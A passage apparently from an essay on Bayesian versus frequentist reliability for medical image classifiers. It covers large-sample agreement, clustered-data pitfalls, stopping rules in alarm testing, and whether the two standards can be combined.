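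*Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (2019) objects to treating high overall accuracy in cross-validation as a reason to rely on a model. It proposes classifiers that abstain when nearby cases don't provide enough support for a prediction. An engineer must still decide what counts as nearby. A Bayesian doesn't have to choose a single group, because she can use everything she knows about the patient. But her prior and likelihood must specify how much other emergency patients, and other patients with scarred lungs, reveal about an emergency patient with scarred lungs. With only two such cases, that assumption largely determines her answer.

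### Why large samples bring the answers together

For 200 errors in 10,000 images, the Bayesian and frequentist intervals were almost identical. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains why. For an error rate p and an observed rate p̂ in a large sample of fixed size n,

posterior for p ≈ Normal(p̂, p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The log-likelihood is nearly quadratic around its peak. As n grows, the range of plausible rates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so any continuous prior that is positive there becomes almost flat across it. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points and a 95% interval from 1.73% to 2.27%. Frequentists get the same interval from the usual normal approximation, and in repeated large samples about 95% of such intervals contain the true rate.

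The theorem requires a fixed, finite number of unknowns, a smooth likelihood, and a true value that the data can identify and that lies inside its range. Large neural networks usually don't meet these conditions, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. The true source must also be among those the analyst considers. If the 10,000 images come from 2,000 patients with identical results within each patient, the real standard deviation is 0.31 points, and both schools' standard intervals contain a true error of 2% only about 62% of the time. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that their shared assumptions are true.

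### Twelve alarms and two stopping rules

Bayesians and frequentists can disagree even when they accept the same model of the data. Suppose radiologists check 12 independent alarms and find that nine are correct and three are false. They want to know whether this is evidence against the hypothesis that only half of all alarms are correct.

If they had planned to check exactly 12 alarms, a result at least this favourable means three false alarms or fewer. Under the hypothesis, its probability is

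(1 + 12 + 66 + 220)/4,096 = 7.3%

If they had planned to continue until the third false alarm, a result at least this favourable means needing 12 alarms or more. There must then be at most two false alarms among the first 11, which has probability

(1 + 11 + 55)/2,048 = 3.3%

A frequentist test at the 5% level therefore rejects the hypothesis under one plan but not the other, even though the radiologists saw the same alarms.

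The plan makes no difference to a Bayesian. If a share q of alarms are correct, the likelihood is 220q⁹(1 − q)³ under one plan and 55q⁹(1 − q)³ under the other. The constants 220 and 55 cancel in Bayes' theorem, so with a uniform prior, the probability that more than half of all alarms are correct is 95.4% under both plans. The Bayesian finds it absurd to draw different conclusions from the same 12 alarms because of the radiologists' unspoken intentions.

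The frequentist worries about a company that keeps testing until it gets the result it wants. Suppose that after every 100 alarms, up to 1,000, the company tests the hypothesis that exactly half of all alarms are correct, and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level. Even if the hypothesis is true, the company will get such a result roughly one time in five. If it can keep testing indefinitely, it is certain to get one eventually, and a Bayesian's 95% interval based on a uniform prior will also exclude the true value at some point.

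Her defence is that if the true share is drawn from her prior, 95% of her intervals will contain it, whichever of these stopping rules the company uses. The frequentist wants protection whatever the true share is, even if it is exactly one half, a value to which a uniform prior gives probability zero. A Bayesian who takes that value seriously can give it a prior probability of 50%. If the share is one half, the chance that her posterior probability for it ever falls below 5% is then at most 1 in 19, however long the company continues. But she cannot give every possible share such a large prior probability.

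### Can the standards be combined?

Gelman and Shalizi use frequentist checks to test Bayesian models. A strict subjective Bayesian objects that such checks depend on data nobody observed. To simulate the 12 alarms, the analyst must decide whether the simulation stops after 12 alarms or after the third false one, so the stopping rule matters again. And if she abandons her prior after a failed check instead of updating it by Bayes' theorem, her plan for revising beliefs is open to Lewis's betting argument. The objection is strong if she has already considered every model she could believe, but much weaker if the check reveals a possibility she had overlooked, as it did when all the errors fell on a few patients.

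Another proposal, which Lin traces to Freedman, restricts priors to those that lead to the truth in every world the background assumptions allow. The subjectivist answers that a prior should express her opinion, and that she has no reason to protect herself against worlds she gives probability zero. She could also comply by changing her prior only slightly. Suppose she believes that a classifier misses fewer than 1% of collapsed lungs, and gives all higher miss rates a total probability of one in a billion. Her posterior will then converge to the true rate if it is 2%, but she will need data on more than 5,000 collapsed lungs before she takes rates above 1% seriously. Complying with the restriction therefore means misstating her beliefs, and it gives the frequentist little protection at realistic sample sizes.

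Lin's unification would judge methods by the highest achievable standard of reliability across all the worlds an inquirer leaves open. The subjectivist agrees that she should assess methods from her own standpoint, but holds that this standpoint includes how probable she considers each world. She sees no reason to choose a method that does worse in the worlds she expects in order to guard against one she gives a one-in-a-billion chance. Lin can object that her probabilities may be badly wrong, to which she can reply that his background assumptions may be too. Neither standard is more basic, since each side argues from its own view of whether possible worlds should be weighted by probability.

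Guarantees that don't depend on a prior have a practical advantage in public decisions. A company that sells a classifier, the regulator and the patients may have very different priors, and the company benefits from an optimistic one. They can all accept a guarantee of a low error rate in every world they jointly leave open, without first agreeing on how probable each world is. Otsuka notes that drug approval already requires some form of statistical testing, so the legitimacy of drug approval rests partly on this kind of justification. A doctor deciding whether to treat one patient doesn't need a neutral standard and can use what she knows about how common the condition is.
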